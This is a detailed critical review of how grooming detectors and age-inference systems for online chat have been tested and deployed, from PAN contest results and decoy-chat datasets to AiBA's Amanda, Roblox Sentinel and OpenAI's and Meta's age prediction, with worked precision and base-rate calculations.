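Some developers have proposed acting on the estimate much sooner. From August 2023 to August 2024, NTNU and TUKE, the Technical University of Košice in Slovakia, ran a joint project on using voice and typing rhythm to infer a chat user's age group and gender. (NTNU's earlier work had led to a spin-off company, AiBA, which analyses text and typing.) According to TUKE's *Fake-Detect Project*, the system would warn the chat partner of a mismatch as early as possible, before an offender could form a bond with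 a child. An early warning could protect a child from a man posing as a girl. But the system would have the least data at that point, and if no moderator checked the warning first, a false alarm could lead a trans girl's new friend to think she was lying about who she was.

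## Tests on decoy chats and on convicted offenders' chats

The adults in the role-play experiments were volunteers. To test software on people who really tried to groom a child, researchers need offenders' own chats. Most of those they have used come from one website, Perverted Justice, where an adult posed as the child in every chat.

Perverted Justice was a volunteer organisation whose members acted as decoys, recorded their chats with adults who sought sex, and passed the evidence to the police. Gupta, Kumaraguru and Sureka (2012), in *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming*, reported that this work led to 505 convictions between June 2004 and February 2010. They downloaded 502 chats, about 8.7 million words, from the organisation's site.

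This collection became a standard source because chats with real victims are hard to get. The review by An and colleagues lists 22 computational studies that used these chats or a contest collection whose offenders came from them.

Volunteers inserted their own comments between the lines of the chats, and the site didn't release the original logs, so outsiders can't check whether the chats are complete.

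A psychologist on Gupta's team divided 75 of the decoy chats into six stages: making friends, building a relationship, assessing the risk of discovery, claiming a special bond, talking about sex, and proposing a meeting. Building a relationship took up more of the chats than talking about sex did, and the men proposed meetings throughout. Software that counts sexual words would therefore ignore most of what these men wrote. But a decoy who wants evidence has a reason to keep a man talking, so the proportions may be different when a man writes to a real child.

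Early detectors scored well on this material because the tests were easy. Peersman describes one that distinguished offenders from decoys with an F-score of 93.4%, but the test included no ordinary conversations. Another separated 200 Perverted Justice chats from 192 other texts with an F-score of 91.7%. About half the texts in that test involved an offender, a higher share than in a real chat room.

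### The PAN 2012 contest

PAN, the series of shared tasks that also covered author profiling, set a harder test in 2012. The organisers mixed Perverted Justice chats with a much larger number of conversations from public chat rooms and from Omegle, a site that paired strangers for anonymous chats. Some of the added conversations were sexual chats between adults. The training data included 97,671 users, of whom 142 (about one in 690) were offenders.

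The winning team, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues from Mexico, split the task in two. One classifier picked out suspicious conversations, and a second decided which participant was the offender and which the supposed victim. The first step removed most of the ordinary users, so offenders made up close to half of the participants left for the second classifier.

PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012) ranked the 16 teams by a version of the F-score with a weight, β:

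F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

The ordinary F-score uses β = 1, which weights precision and recall equally. PAN scored the identification of offenders with β = 0.5, which gives precision more weight. The winners scored 0.935 by this measure, and Peersman gives their ordinary F-score as 87.3%. Together, these scores imply a precision of about 98% and a recall of about 79%. Almost everyone the system flagged was an offender, but it missed about one offender in five.

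The rarity of offenders also lowered other teams' scores. Bogdanova and colleagues had earlier reported accuracies of 92% and 94% at telling Perverted Justice offenders from other chatters, but Bogdanova and Rosso scored 0.03 in the contest. Although they may have entered a different system, the gap is a reason to be cautious about results from small, balanced collections.

The Antwerp researchers behind the Netlog studies came sixth in the contest. They had previously proposed estimating every user's age and gender first, but the contest data included neither, so they couldn't train or check such a step. *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms* (Peersman, Vaassen and colleagues, 2012) explains that they relied on the words of the chats instead. The field's most widely used contest therefore couldn't show whether author profiling helps to detect grooming.

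Comparing versions of their entry shows where the false alarms came from. One classifier scored each message separately and averaged the scores of each user's ten most suspicious messages. Another judged all of a user's messages together, after a word list had removed users who never wrote anything suspicious. The team then combined the two classifiers, and later added a rule that a conversation could contain only one offender. They tested each version on about 32,000 users held back from training, 60 of whom were offenders.

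| Version | Offenders found (of 60) | Other users wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single messages | 56 | 93 |
| All of a user's messages | 49 | 7 |
| Weighted combination | 51 | 10 |
| Combination with one offender per conversation | 51 | 3 |

The 93 false alarms in the top row affected only 0.3% of the innocent users, yet they outnumbered the offenders. The final version did far better, but its recall fell from 85% to 60% on the contest's test data. Its precision there was still good, as 152 of the 170 people it flagged were offenders.

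### Finding the incriminating lines

PAN also asked the teams to mark the lines in which an offender's behaviour was most distinctive. This matters because a moderator who receives only a name has to read everything that person wrote.

The results were much worse. The Antwerp team marked lines that matched a dictionary of six themes, including requests for pictures, proposals to meet, and questions about whether an adult was nearby. Of the 4,717 lines they marked, 1,688 were on the organisers' list. This gives a precision of 35.8%, a recall of 26.1% and an F-score of 30.2%. According to Peersman, this was the best ordinary F-score in the contest.

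PAN ranked this part by F-score with β = 3, which strongly favours recall, and Grozea and Popescu won with 0.476. If their ordinary F-score was no higher than 30.2%, they must have found more than half of the listed lines but been wrong about at least roughly four in five of the lines they marked. Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, who were best at identifying offenders, came second to last with 0.0002.

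Some of this failure may come from the task itself, because the organisers gave the teams no guidelines on which lines counted as grooming. People could reasonably disagree about whether "are you home alone?" is more distinctive than the compliment before it. The low scores may therefore partly reflect how well each team guessed the organisers' definition. Even so, a system can evidently classify a person correctly without identifying the lines that show grooming.

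### Offenders' chats in the 2013 profiling contest

PAN's 2013 contest on age and gender came closer to testing author profiling on offenders. PAN said in its task description that the data would include texts by people pretending to be minors, such as chat lines from sexual predators. The programs had to classify each writer as aged 13 to 17, 23 to 27, or 33 to 47.

Offenders' chats and sexual chats between adults together made up 82 of the 25,440 English test entries, about 0.3%, so a program could have misclassified all of them without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy. PAN's ranking gives a single figure for all the entries and no separate score for the offenders, so it can't show whether any program detected a false age.

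Overall accuracy was modest. The best team got both the age group and the gender right for 39% of the English entries, compared with a baseline of 16.5%. The highest accuracy on age alone was about 66%, but a program that put everybody in the oldest group would have scored 57%.

The description is also odd because, in a Perverted Justice chat, the decoy is the person certainly pretending to be a minor. The offender may well have given his real age, as most offenders did in the US arrest surveys. If so, his chat lines can test whether software recognises an adult, but not whether it recognises an adult pretending to be a minor.

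### What decoy chats leave out

Decoys don't respond as children do. A child may get bored, take fright, change the subject or block the offender, while a decoy wants to keep the chat going. Peersman adds that this probably changes the offender's language too, because he adapts what he writes to the answers he gets. A detector trained on his messages to decoys therefore learns how men write to cooperative adults.

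Villatoro-Tello and colleagues assumed that offenders usually approach children in the same way. Peersman points out that this conflicts with the European research, which found three types of offender. Since decoy collections contain few hyper-sexual offenders, the team's high score may be partly due to a lack of variety among the offenders.

As with Meyer's result, the classifiers may have learned to recognise where a chat came from. The offenders' chats in PAN 2012 came from one source and the ordinary users' chats from others, and the organisers didn't remove clues to the source. This could have inflated every team's score.

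The Antwerp team's mistakes fit this suspicion. Their system sometimes labelled both people in a conversation as offenders, and a rule allowing only one offender per conversation removed seven of its ten false alarms. Peersman and colleagues thought the decoys may have picked up the offenders' vocabulary. That may be right, but a classifier that had only learned to recognise the website would make the same mistake.

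The site's habits don't help identify which of two people in the same chat is the offender. But the other person is a trained adult volunteer, so a method that can tell an offender from a decoy may not be able to tell him from a real thirteen-year-old.

Decoy chats are not a fair test of a system that looks for conversations between an adult and a child, because a better age classifier can make the system perform worse. If the classifier correctly labels both the offender and the decoy as adults, the system will dismiss the chat. A less accurate classifier that mistakes the decoy for a child would lead the system to flag the chat and catch the offender.

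Comparing decoy chats with real ones would show how much the use of decoys matters. An and colleagues mention research that combined Perverted Justice logs with victims' accounts from court reports. Such research can show whether the same tactics appear in both, but it is less useful for checking a classifier, because a victim's account doesn't preserve the offender's spelling or the order of his messages.

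Lykousas and Patsakis collected 39 million messages that real users sent to real broadcasters on LiveMe, a live-streaming app. They found users evading the app's filters with altered spellings and emojis. But the messages came from ordinary use of the app rather than from criminal cases, and the most the researchers could say about age was that some of the grooming may have targeted minors. Because the dataset has no confirmed offenders, nobody can use it to calculate a detector's recall.

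### Thirteen convicted men

With the help of Belgian police, Peersman copied Flemish chats between confirmed offenders and real victims from the files of recently closed court cases against 13 men. Police computer crime units had taken the conversations from the offender's or the victim's computer. Some survived only as printouts, which Peersman scanned and corrected by hand.

The thesis reports 50 conversations, in which the men wrote about 2,000 messages, but its table of offenders adds up to 54 conversations and slightly fewer messages. The figures below come from that table and use the names of the three European types introduced earlier.

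| Type of offender | Men | Identity used | Men who made threats | Conversations | Messages by the men |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Intimacy-seeking | 7 | Own | 0 | 9 | 916 |
| Adaptable | 3 | False (2), both (1) | 0 | 12 | 474 |
| Hyper-sexual | 3 | False | 3 | 33 | 576 |

Peersman assigned the types according to the identities the men used and whether they made threats, so the neat pattern in the table does not independently support the typology. According to the text, five men posed as adolescents in at least one conversation, but the table lists six who used a false identity at least some of the time. One of the six may have pretended to be another adult, or the text may have left out the man who used both kinds of identity.

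Either way, the share who lied, 38% or 46%, is well above the 5% and 20% in the US surveys. But the sample is only thirteen men whose chats happened to be available, so it can't establish a rate for Belgium, let alone for offenders in general.

The table is relevant to the earlier concern that offenders who lie may leave too little text to analyse. The six men with false identities wrote an average of 23 messages per conversation, compared with 102 for the others. Much of this gap is due to one man, who had 31 conversations and wrote about 13 messages in each. Across all their conversations, however, the men who lied wrote more, with an average of about 175 messages each compared with 131 for the others. A platform could collect enough text from such a man if he used one account for all his victims, but not if he opened a new one each time.

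### All thirteen labelled as adults

Peersman ran the message-level classifier from the role-play study on these chats, and it labelled all 13 men as over 20, including those who had posed as adolescents. One of the impostors had written only 31 messages, totalling 211 words and other tokens.

The test on convicted offenders' chats is the best direct evidence that an age classifier can detect offenders who lie about their age. The men weren't acting in an experiment, and some had kept up their false identity well enough to abuse a child. The test also answers the doubt that the secondary school teachers in the role-play may have been unusually easy to detect, because these men had different backgrounds and motives.

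The sample is small, though. Correct results for all thirteen men are compatible with a true recall as low as about 75%, or about 50% for the five or six who lied.

A more serious gap is that Peersman reports no result for any real child in these chats. A program that labelled everybody an adult would also have scored 13 out of 13. The same classifier wrongly flagged 37.5% of the children in the role-play, so it may have flagged children in these chats too. If it had flagged people in the court-file chats at random at that rate, it would have had about a three in a million chance of flagging all 13 men. The classifier was therefore probably detecting something about adults' writing, unless it flags children far more often in this kind of chat than it did in the role-play.

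The court files could have helped to settle this because they contained the victims' replies. These came from the same conversations, sites and years as the offenders' messages, so comparing the two would have removed most of the differences that spoil the contest data. The victims were few and not typical of all children, but even a rough count of how many the classifier labelled as adults would have made the result much more informative.

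### Age first, then the language of grooming

Seven of the 13 men had used their own identities, so a check for false profiles would have missed them however well it estimated age. Peersman's full design avoids this by classifying every user as an adult or an adolescent, regardless of the age on their profile. A second step searches the messages for signs of grooming.

Estimating age first is meant to prevent the false alarms that flirting causes. An operator could ignore conversations between two adults or two teenagers and examine only those between an adult and a child.

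That works only if the age step rarely makes mistakes about children. Suppose it labels every adult correctly but labels a child as an adult with probability *q*, independently for each child. It then mistakes a conversation between an offender and a child for one between two adults with probability *q*, and the offender escapes. It mistakes a conversation between two children for one between an adult and a child with probability

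2*q*(1 − *q*).

At the Netlog error rate of 4%, the system would miss 4% of the offenders' conversations and examine about 8% of those between children. At the role-play error rate of 37.5%, these shares would rise to more than a third and 47%. An error that seems to be only a false alarm in a profile check can therefore also cause the system to miss an offender.

For the second step, Peersman had no messages already labelled as grooming. Clustering software sorted the messages of 11 of the men into groups with similar vocabulary. Peersman read the groups and identified six themes: making contact and checking for adult supervision, compliments, requests for pictures or a meeting, presenting sexual acts as harmless (for example, as practice), remarks about the body, and explicit sexual talk.

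Peersman then built a dictionary for each theme by translating the English list from the Antwerp team's 2012 entry into Dutch and adding synonyms. To find chat spellings to add, Peersman used word2vec, a program that identifies words that occur in similar contexts.

The chats of the remaining two men, who had both used false identities, served as the test. The dictionary classified about 90% of their 325 messages correctly, either by assigning the right theme or by assigning none when none applied. It was most reliable for explicit talk, with 100% precision and 90% recall. For contact and isolation, precision was only 50%. The test was not entirely independent, because word2vec was trained on all the offenders' chats, including these two men's.

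These figures are far better than the 30% from the contest, but the tasks were different. Peersman's dictionary had to recognise, for instance, that a message was a compliment, while the PAN teams had to find the lines in a whole collection of chats that were most distinctive of an offender. A friendly message between teenagers may also be a compliment, and Peersman didn't run the dictionary on ordinary flirting. So neither step of the design has a measured false-alarm rate on the conversations it was supposed to distinguish from grooming.

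### Newer detectors and language models

Later research has mostly left out the age step. In a review that runs to December 2025, An and colleagues group the features that grooming detectors use into four families: content, emotion, psychological traits, and the frequency and structure of words. None of these is an estimate of the writer's age or gender. The methods have still become more powerful. Some researchers replaced word counts with word embeddings, which represent each word as numbers learned from the contexts in which it appears. Others used neural networks, which find patterns in a chat without hand-picked features.

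A large language model could make age part of grooming detection again without a separate classifier. An operator can ask it in one request who seems to be an adult, who seems to be a child, and whether one is grooming the other. The system tested on Chinese dialogues did part of this by recognising minors, but those dialogues contained no offenders.

Such a detector could score well on the old collections partly because it had memorized them. Perverted Justice published its chats on the open web, so the detector's training data may include them, along with news of the convictions. The chats from the Belgian court files would be a better test because they were never public, but that also means few researchers can use them.

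It may also be hard to find out whether such a system uses inferred age. A researcher can inspect a dictionary or a list of counted features to see whether age is involved. But even if an operator asks a language model only about grooming, its answer may depend on an estimate that one person is 40 and the other 13, and its explanation may omit this estimate. If the estimate is wrong and both people are teenagers, a moderator would see them flirting and a warning with no obvious cause.

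## Screening systems in use on platforms

Platforms already use software to look for grooming and to estimate users' ages, but the main examples don't work the way the Antwerp researchers proposed. Roblox compares messages with earlier cases of abuse and doesn't need to know the writer's age or gender. OpenAI and Meta estimate age to find minors with adult accounts, not adults posing as children. The Norwegian company AiBA set out to check profiles against typing rhythm and writing style, but the tool it now sells appears to rely mainly on what people say.

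### AiBA's original idea

AiBA grew out of research on typing rhythm at the Norwegian university NTNU. According to *Chat Room safety*, a master's thesis from the project, the name stands for Author Input Behavioral Analysis. NTNU's *Help us stop online child abusers* describes the plan for a program that would learn how men and women of different ages type and write, then check whether a chat user fits the age and gender they have given.

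To train the program, the researchers asked volunteers to chat with anonymous strangers for four weeks, in Norwegian or English, through an app built for the purpose. The volunteers had little reason to lie about themselves, so the program couldn't learn from their chats how a man types while posing as a girl.

AiBA has publicly claimed high accuracy for its method. In 2022, Norwegian SciTech News' *Algorithms can prevent online abuse* reported that typing behaviour reveals with 80% accuracy whether a person is male or female, young or old, and that adding the person's words raises this above 90%. The article doesn't describe a test behind either figure or give the age at which "young" ends, which matters because the Netlog results showed that the task is much easier when the two age groups are far apart.

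The group's published 2019 experiment reached only 72% accuracy on gender using typing rhythm, and less when it added writing style. That result doesn't support the claim that adding words takes accuracy above 90%, though the company may have done better since then in unpublished work.

The method may need a lot of typing. Undark's *To Curb Online Sexual Abuse of Children, Experts Look to AI* (2025) describes a later student project, a 2023 thesis by Oliver Tverrå, supervised by Patrick Bours, the NTNU professor behind AiBA. Tverrå's model needed more than 1,600 keystrokes to reach 87.5% accuracy on gender. At five or six keystrokes per word, that is about 300 words, or roughly 60 messages of the length adults wrote in Peersman's role-play. The men with false identities in the Belgian court files wrote an average of 23 messages per conversation, so most of those conversations would probably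 have ended before the model reached that accuracy.

Tverrå had data from only 56 people. Even if all of them had been test subjects, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. Tverrå told Undark that the algorithm was not robust enough and that people who overestimate such a system may trust someone they shouldn't.

Outside Norway, Pentel tried to separate children aged 10 to 15 from older users, which is closer to what child protection needs. According to *Keystroke Dynamics*, the best F-score from keyboard data was 0.73 for both age and gender. People aged 16 to 29 typed faster than other age groups, so slow typing might suggest either a child or an older adult.

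*Online Grooming Detection on Social Media Platforms* includes a 2019 paper by Borj and Bours of the NTNU group on using typing rhythm to detect people who lie about their identity. This fits AiBA's original aim better than predicting the gender of honest users, though people who lie at a researcher's request may type differently from practised offenders.

### What AiBA sells now

Bours and his colleagues founded the company in 2022 to sell a moderation tool called Amanda. They named the tool after Amanda Todd, a Canadian girl who died by suicide at 15 after a man more than twice her age extorted and harassed her online.

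A platform that buys Amanda gives it access to users' posts and private messages, and users agree to this in the platform's terms of service. The tool assigns each conversation a risk score and updates it with every message. Bours told Undark that a score of seven, for example, might rise to nine when one person asks whether the other is home alone. If the score passes a set threshold, the system deletes the messages and alerts the platform's moderators. *We do this because it's necessary, not easy* (2024), a profile of the company by Forskningsparken, the science park where it has an office, describes a milder response, in which Amanda pauses the chat until a person has reviewed it.

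Moderators can dismiss a flagged case or block the user, but a false alarm can interrupt two children's conversation, or delete part of it, before a moderator reviews the case.

Sources differ on whether Amanda still checks age and gender. Stella Polaris (2023), a database of child-protection technology, lists it as using keystrokes to determine both. *Detection of unwanted internet behaviour powered by machine learning*, the CORDIS entry for an EU-funded AiBA project, says the system will detect fake profiles in real time and has accurately determined chatters' age group and gender from short texts. But Undark, reporting from Norway two years later, describes Amanda as software that analyses words and sentences, and distinguishes it from keystroke research.

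The most recent account, *Fra forskning til bedrift for å gjøre oss tryggere på internett* by Forskningsrådet (the Research Council of Norway), also leaves out profiling. It gives examples of the signs Amanda uses to detect possible abuse: how often someone sends messages, repeated questions about personal information, and attempts to move the conversation to a private channel. These are only examples, so they don't prove that AiBA has dropped age and gender profiling. Bours's university page, NTNU's *Patrick Bours*, still lists fake-profile detection among his research topics. The most likely explanation is that profiling remains a research project while the company sells a grooming detector.

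There are practical reasons for such a change. Each customer would have to build keystroke recording into its app, and AiBA has also expanded into speech. Techopedia's *AI Voice Moderation Changes How Games Handle Toxicity, Grooming, and Radicalization* reports that the company has partnered with 4Players to add Amanda to ODIN, a voice-chat service for games. 4Players says the system works from transcripts, which lack two of the main sources of evidence for author profiling, keystrokes and the speaker's spelling habits.

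Amanda's developers first trained it on an archive of chats between sex offenders and people posing as children, then added customers' data. The combined collection had about 28,000 conversations involving some 50,000 people, including hundreds of offenders. In 2023 a Norwegian police district agreed to let the developers train Amanda on the chats of offenders it had investigated and prosecuted. If those chats involved real children, they could help offset the weaknesses of chats with decoys, but Undark doesn't report how many of the chats AiBA has received or whether they improved the results.

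The company's main performance claim is that Amanda detects predatory conversations quickly. Bours's team said it needed an average of 40 messages when they first tested it in 2019. CORDIS puts the figure at fewer than 20 messages, while Forskningsparken puts it at fewer than 20 "message exchanges". If an exchange means a message and its reply, that could be nearly 40 messages, so it isn't clear how much the tool improved. According to Undark, nobody has independently verified its accuracy.

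A detector's speed is also hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold makes any detector faster but increases its false alarms, so the figures of 40 and 20 could both be accurate for the same software.

Bours has also tried to find offenders from the patterns of their chats instead of the text. He told Norwegian SciTech News that his team had analysed 2.5 million chats this way and found several cases of grooming that they would otherwise have missed. One such pattern might be an account that starts conversations with dozens of children. This method would catch offenders who are honest about their age as well as those who lie. The article doesn't report how many innocent users showed the same patterns.

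MovieStarPlanet, a Danish game for children and teenagers with about 10 million monthly users, uses AiBA's tool Amanda, and Rovio has agreed to integrate it into Angry Birds. According to Forskningsrådet, AiBA was raising 25 to 30 million kroner in 2026 and said its technology had analysed nearly 5 billion messages. Stella Polaris listed the tool as "in use" in April 2023, but in January 2024 AiBA's chief executive, Hege Tokerud, still described it as "about to be usable" and its customers as pilots.

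Using a British model of the costs of online abuse, AiBA estimates that it has prevented abuse that would have cost society more than €100 million. The estimate depends on a guess about how many of the conversations AiBA stopped would have led to abuse. It is too high if the company counts false alarms as prevented crimes.

### How Roblox Sentinel works

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, began using a detector called Sentinel in late 2024 and later made it open source. Sentinel has two collections of examples. The "positive index" comes from users with a long, clean record, and the "negative index" comes from conversations in which moderators found clear evidence that someone had endangered a child. According to Roblox, the negative index needs only about 13,000 examples, which is useful because confirmed grooming is rare.

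Sentinel turns each new message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Messages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then measures how close the message is to the examples in each index. For two embeddings **a** and **b**, the measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions in the two lists and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the lists' overall size. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.

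Roblox's Sentinel gives a message a higher risk score the closer it is to known harmful examples, and discards messages that don't clearly resemble either harmful or harmless ones. Roblox gives "Where are you from?" as a message that matches the harmful examples. Children often ask each other this, so one match can't justify a flag, and Sentinel collects more messages to check whether the pattern continues.

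Like pooling in Peersman's role-play, averaging the scores would let many harmless messages outweigh a few harmful ones. Sentinel instead looks at skewness, which measures whether a few unusually high scores stretch the distribution upwards. A standard formula is

skewness = (1/*n*) × Σ ((*x*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*)³,

where *x*ᵢ is the score of each of the *n* messages, *m* is their average and *s* their standard deviation. Cubing gives the most unusual scores much more influence.

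Two hypothetical users each send 20 messages. Ten of the first user's messages score 0.13 and ten score 0.23, while eighteen of the second user's score 0.1 and two score 0.9. Both users average 0.18, but the skewness is 0 for the first and about 2.7 for the second.

Skewness alone would miss an offender whose messages are mostly harmful. With eighteen scores of 0.9 and two of 0.1, the skewness would be −2.7. Sentinel avoids this by also flagging users whose messages strongly match the harmful examples overall. This matters for the hyper-sexual offenders in the European typology, who may write few harmless messages.

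Roblox argues that measuring skewness instead of counting matches protects talkative users from false alarms. Skewness alone doesn't do this, because it rises as high scores become rarer. A child with one accidental score of 0.9 and ninety-nine scores of 0.1 would have a skewness of 9.8, far above that of the suspicious user in the example. The protection must come largely from Roblox's correction for how much a person writes.

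When Sentinel flags a user, a trained analyst reviews the case. Roblox says these analysts are typically former CIA or FBI agents and other experts. Their decisions feed back into the indexes, which helps the system keep up with new slang and tactics. As a result, the indexes mainly reflect the kinds of grooming that Roblox has already found.

None of these steps requires an estimate of the writer's age or gender, so a grooming detector can work without author profiling. Age may still influence the scores indirectly. If adults wrote most of the harmful examples and children most of the safe ones, an adult's ordinary message might be scored as slightly more harmful because of its style. Roblox could test this by comparing the scores of adults and children with clean records.

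Thorn's *Introducing Safer Predict* describes a product for other platforms that, like Sentinel, searches text for harmful messages and conversations, including sextortion.

### Roblox's published results

Roblox screens text chat with a system called Sentinel, which analyses messages in one-minute snapshots. Users send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day. Roblox says Sentinel helped its staff send about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2025. That is about one report for every 920 million messages.

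These numbers show that the system runs at a very large scale and that analysts found some of its flags serious enough to report. They don't measure its precision, because we don't know how many flagged users the analysts reviewed to find those cases. They could have reviewed 2,000 or 200,000. A report also doesn't prove a crime, and the quality of platforms' reports to the authorities is a separate problem.

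Roblox also attributes 35% of the cases it detected in that period to this proactive approach. This suggests that Sentinel finds cases that might otherwise have depended on a user's complaint. The 35% doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out the cases Roblox missed. If Roblox found 1,000 cases and missed another 1,000, the 350 it found proactively would be 17.5% of all cases.

### Minors with adult accounts

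OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The aim is to limit what teenagers see rather than whom they meet, since ChatGPT users talk to software. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics users discuss. Neither source mentions spelling habits or other features of writing style.

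If the system predicts that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT applies teen protections even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. These protections include reducing graphic violence and restricting sexual or romantic role-play. The account stays active, and OpenAI shows it no advertisements. When the company isn't confident about someone's age, it chooses the safer experience.

A prediction can change, so an adult who has used ChatGPT for months may suddenly face these limits. OpenAI notifies the person, who can appeal by giving a live selfie or a government identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. In Italy, Persona may require both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI stops predicting the user's age once the check is complete. At launch, OpenAI promised that wrongly classified adults would always have a fast way to correct the mistake. By late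 2026, it warned on its help page that the availability of verification varied by account, though accounts already treated as adult do not need it.

A user classified as a teenager knows about the decision and can challenge it, unlike someone misjudged by a hidden gender check. But an adult who values privacy must accept the restrictions for teenagers unless they show their face or an identity document to another company.

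Ortutay (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI*, reports for the Associated Press that Meta's Instagram looks for signs of age in users' posts about birthdays or school, what they like or linger on, who their friends are, and when they log in. For instance, someone who is offline during school hours may be a pupil. Meta has said it also analyses photos for general clues to age, such as height and bone structure. Users can show their age with an identity document, which Meta promises to delete within 30 days.

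In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by 48 US states, the District of Columbia and US territories that it had designed its platforms to addict young people, harming their mental health. The agreement gives the company a year to refine its age checks and requires regular outside audits. It also sets specific goals for how often the system may classify minors as over 18. When Meta removes a user for being under 13, it will also check the ages of that user's friends.

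Ortutay calls a minor classified as an adult a "false positive". The term fits a search for adults, but in a search for minors the same error would more often count as a miss, or false negative.

| Mistake | Searching for adults with child profiles | Searching for minors with adult accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The system takes a child for an adult | An honest child comes under suspicion | A minor goes without protection |
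| The system takes an adult for a child | An impostor goes unnoticed | An adult loses some features |

Meta could meet a goal for reducing the number of minors it classifies as adults by classifying far more adults as teenagers, unless it also had to limit that second error. OpenAI accepts the same tradeoff by treating users as minors when their age is uncertain. This is reasonable when a misclassified adult faces a restricted chatbot and a request for a selfie. In a search for adults posing as children, however, the same default would miss the adults whose age is uncertain, who may be the best at imitating children.

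### Why the age checks can't simply run in reverse

Meta could probably use its existing software to find some adults posing as children, by looking for accounts with a child's stated age and an adult's predicted age. It would be more likely to find careless adults who had used their accounts for years.

But many of the signals would favour the impostor. A man who pretends to be 14 and befriends a school class gains a network of children. He has reason to log in when they do, after school and in the evening. If he fills his profile with a real girl's photos, software that estimates age from pictures will estimate her age instead of his. His birthday posts can give any age he likes. A new account would also have little history to contradict him.

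A similar problem occurred on Pornhub, where other users' reactions to a false female profile made it look more female. Age inference works on most teenagers with adult accounts because they behave like teenagers and have lied only about their age. A groomer, however, has to maintain his false identity to reach his victims, so testing a system on ordinary minors can't show how well it would detect him.

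Checking ages before people can chat is a more direct way to limit contact between adults and children. In 2025, Roblox strongly filtered chats between users who hadn't verified their age and barred under-13s from those chats. By September 2026, according to Ortutay, Roblox required a video selfie from anyone who wanted to chat. Software estimates the person's age from the video, which Roblox says it then deletes.

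An adult can't pass a facial age check by learning teenage slang, but he might use an account that a real child had verified. The age estimates can also be wrong. Some Roblox users have reported errors, and some experts question how reliable facial age estimation is, especially for women and some racial or ethnic groups. A face scan can't detect an adult who states his real age and then writes to a teenager, so a platform still needs either rules about who may contact whom or a detector such as Sentinel.

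### What outsiders cannot verify

To test Amanda fairly, an outsider would need chats that its developers had never used for training. The public decoy collections may not qualify, because the developers began with an archive of the same kind. Results from one platform, such as MovieStarPlanet, also might not apply to another, such as Angry Birds. Bours told Norwegian SciTech News that people write differently on Snapchat and TikTok, and that his team has to allow for this in training.

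Roblox has released Sentinel's code, so other companies can examine and reuse the method. They can't tell from the code alone how often Sentinel makes mistakes on Roblox, because that also depends on the private examples in its indexes and the threshold for a flag. The threshold can change overnight, so an error rate that an operator measured earlier may no longer apply, even if the software is the same.

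Roblox could estimate part of Sentinel's recall from users' complaints. If complaints led analysts to 100 confirmed offenders, and Sentinel had already flagged 40 of them, its recall for offenders whom users complain about would be about 40%. Recall might be lower for offenders whose victims never complain, but this figure would still be more informative than a count of reports.

OpenAI's appeals could likewise provide only a partial check on its age predictions. If 1,000 accounts receive teen protections and 200 of their owners prove that they are adults, at least 20% of those predictions were wrong. The real share could be much higher, since some adults won't bother to appeal or won't want to send a selfie. Appeals would rarely uncover the opposite error, because a 15-year-old whom ChatGPT treats as an adult has little reason to object. To measure that error, OpenAI would need a sample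 of users whose ages it knew from another source.

A single error rate can also hide unequal treatment of different groups. Suppose a tenth of a platform's users write in a second language, and a detector wrongly flags 5.5% of them but only 0.5% of everyone else. The overall rate would be 1%, but second-language writers would be eleven times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Roblox's account of Sentinel and OpenAI's help page give no error rates, either by group or for users as a whole.

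The audits in Meta's settlement could supply some of this information, particularly if the auditors publish their methods and results. Reports to the authorities are harder to follow up. Roblox knows which cases its analysts sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but it may never learn what the police did with them. Finding out how many of those 1,200 reports led investigators to a child in danger would require matching the original flags to the outcomes of the investigations.

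## What the error rates mean when millions are screened

Even a fairly accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when the people it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose a platform screens the accounts of 1,000,000 real children and 1,000 adults posing as children. That ratio is an assumption, because arrest records don't show how many of a platform's child accounts belong to adults.

In Peersman's role-play, the better of the two classifiers flagged all the adults and 37.5% of the children. At those rates, the platform would flag all 1,000 adults but also 375,000 children, so only about 0.3% of the flagged accounts would belong to adults. Even if it flagged only 19% of children, the low end of the plausible range from that small test, that would still be 190,000 children.

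The Isis software was reportedly right in 94% of cases in its own test. If it did equally well on adults and children, which is a generous assumption, it would flag 940 of 1,000 adults and about 60,000 of a million children. Its precision, the share of flagged people who were adults, would be about 1.5%.

Precision depends on the recall (*r*), the false-positive rate (*f*) and the base rate (*b*):

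precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Here *b* is 1,000 out of 1,001,000, or about 0.001, which gives

0.94 × 0.001 / (0.94 × 0.001 + 0.06 × 0.999) ≈ 0.015.

Even if the software caught every adult, precision would rise only from 1.5% to 1.6%. For half of the flags to be correct, the software would have to flag fewer than one real child in 1,000, and none of the age classifiers tested on children's text has come close to that rate.

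### Adding a filter for grooming language

A platform could run a second filter that searches the flagged accounts for grooming language, as Peersman and van de Loo and colleagues proposed. Suppose it passes 80% of the offenders and 1% of the wrongly flagged children to a moderator. For simplicity, the example counts every adult posing as a child as an offender, although some would be police officers.

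| System | Offenders flagged | Children flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Age classifier with the role-play's error rates | 1,000 | 375,000 | 0.3% |
| Age classifier with 94% accuracy on both groups | 940 | 60,000 | 1.5% |
| The 94% classifier, then the grooming filter | 752 | 600 | 56% |

Moderators would have 1,352 accounts to review instead of 60,940, and more than half would belong to offenders. But the system would now miss 248 offenders, 60 at the first step and 188 at the second.

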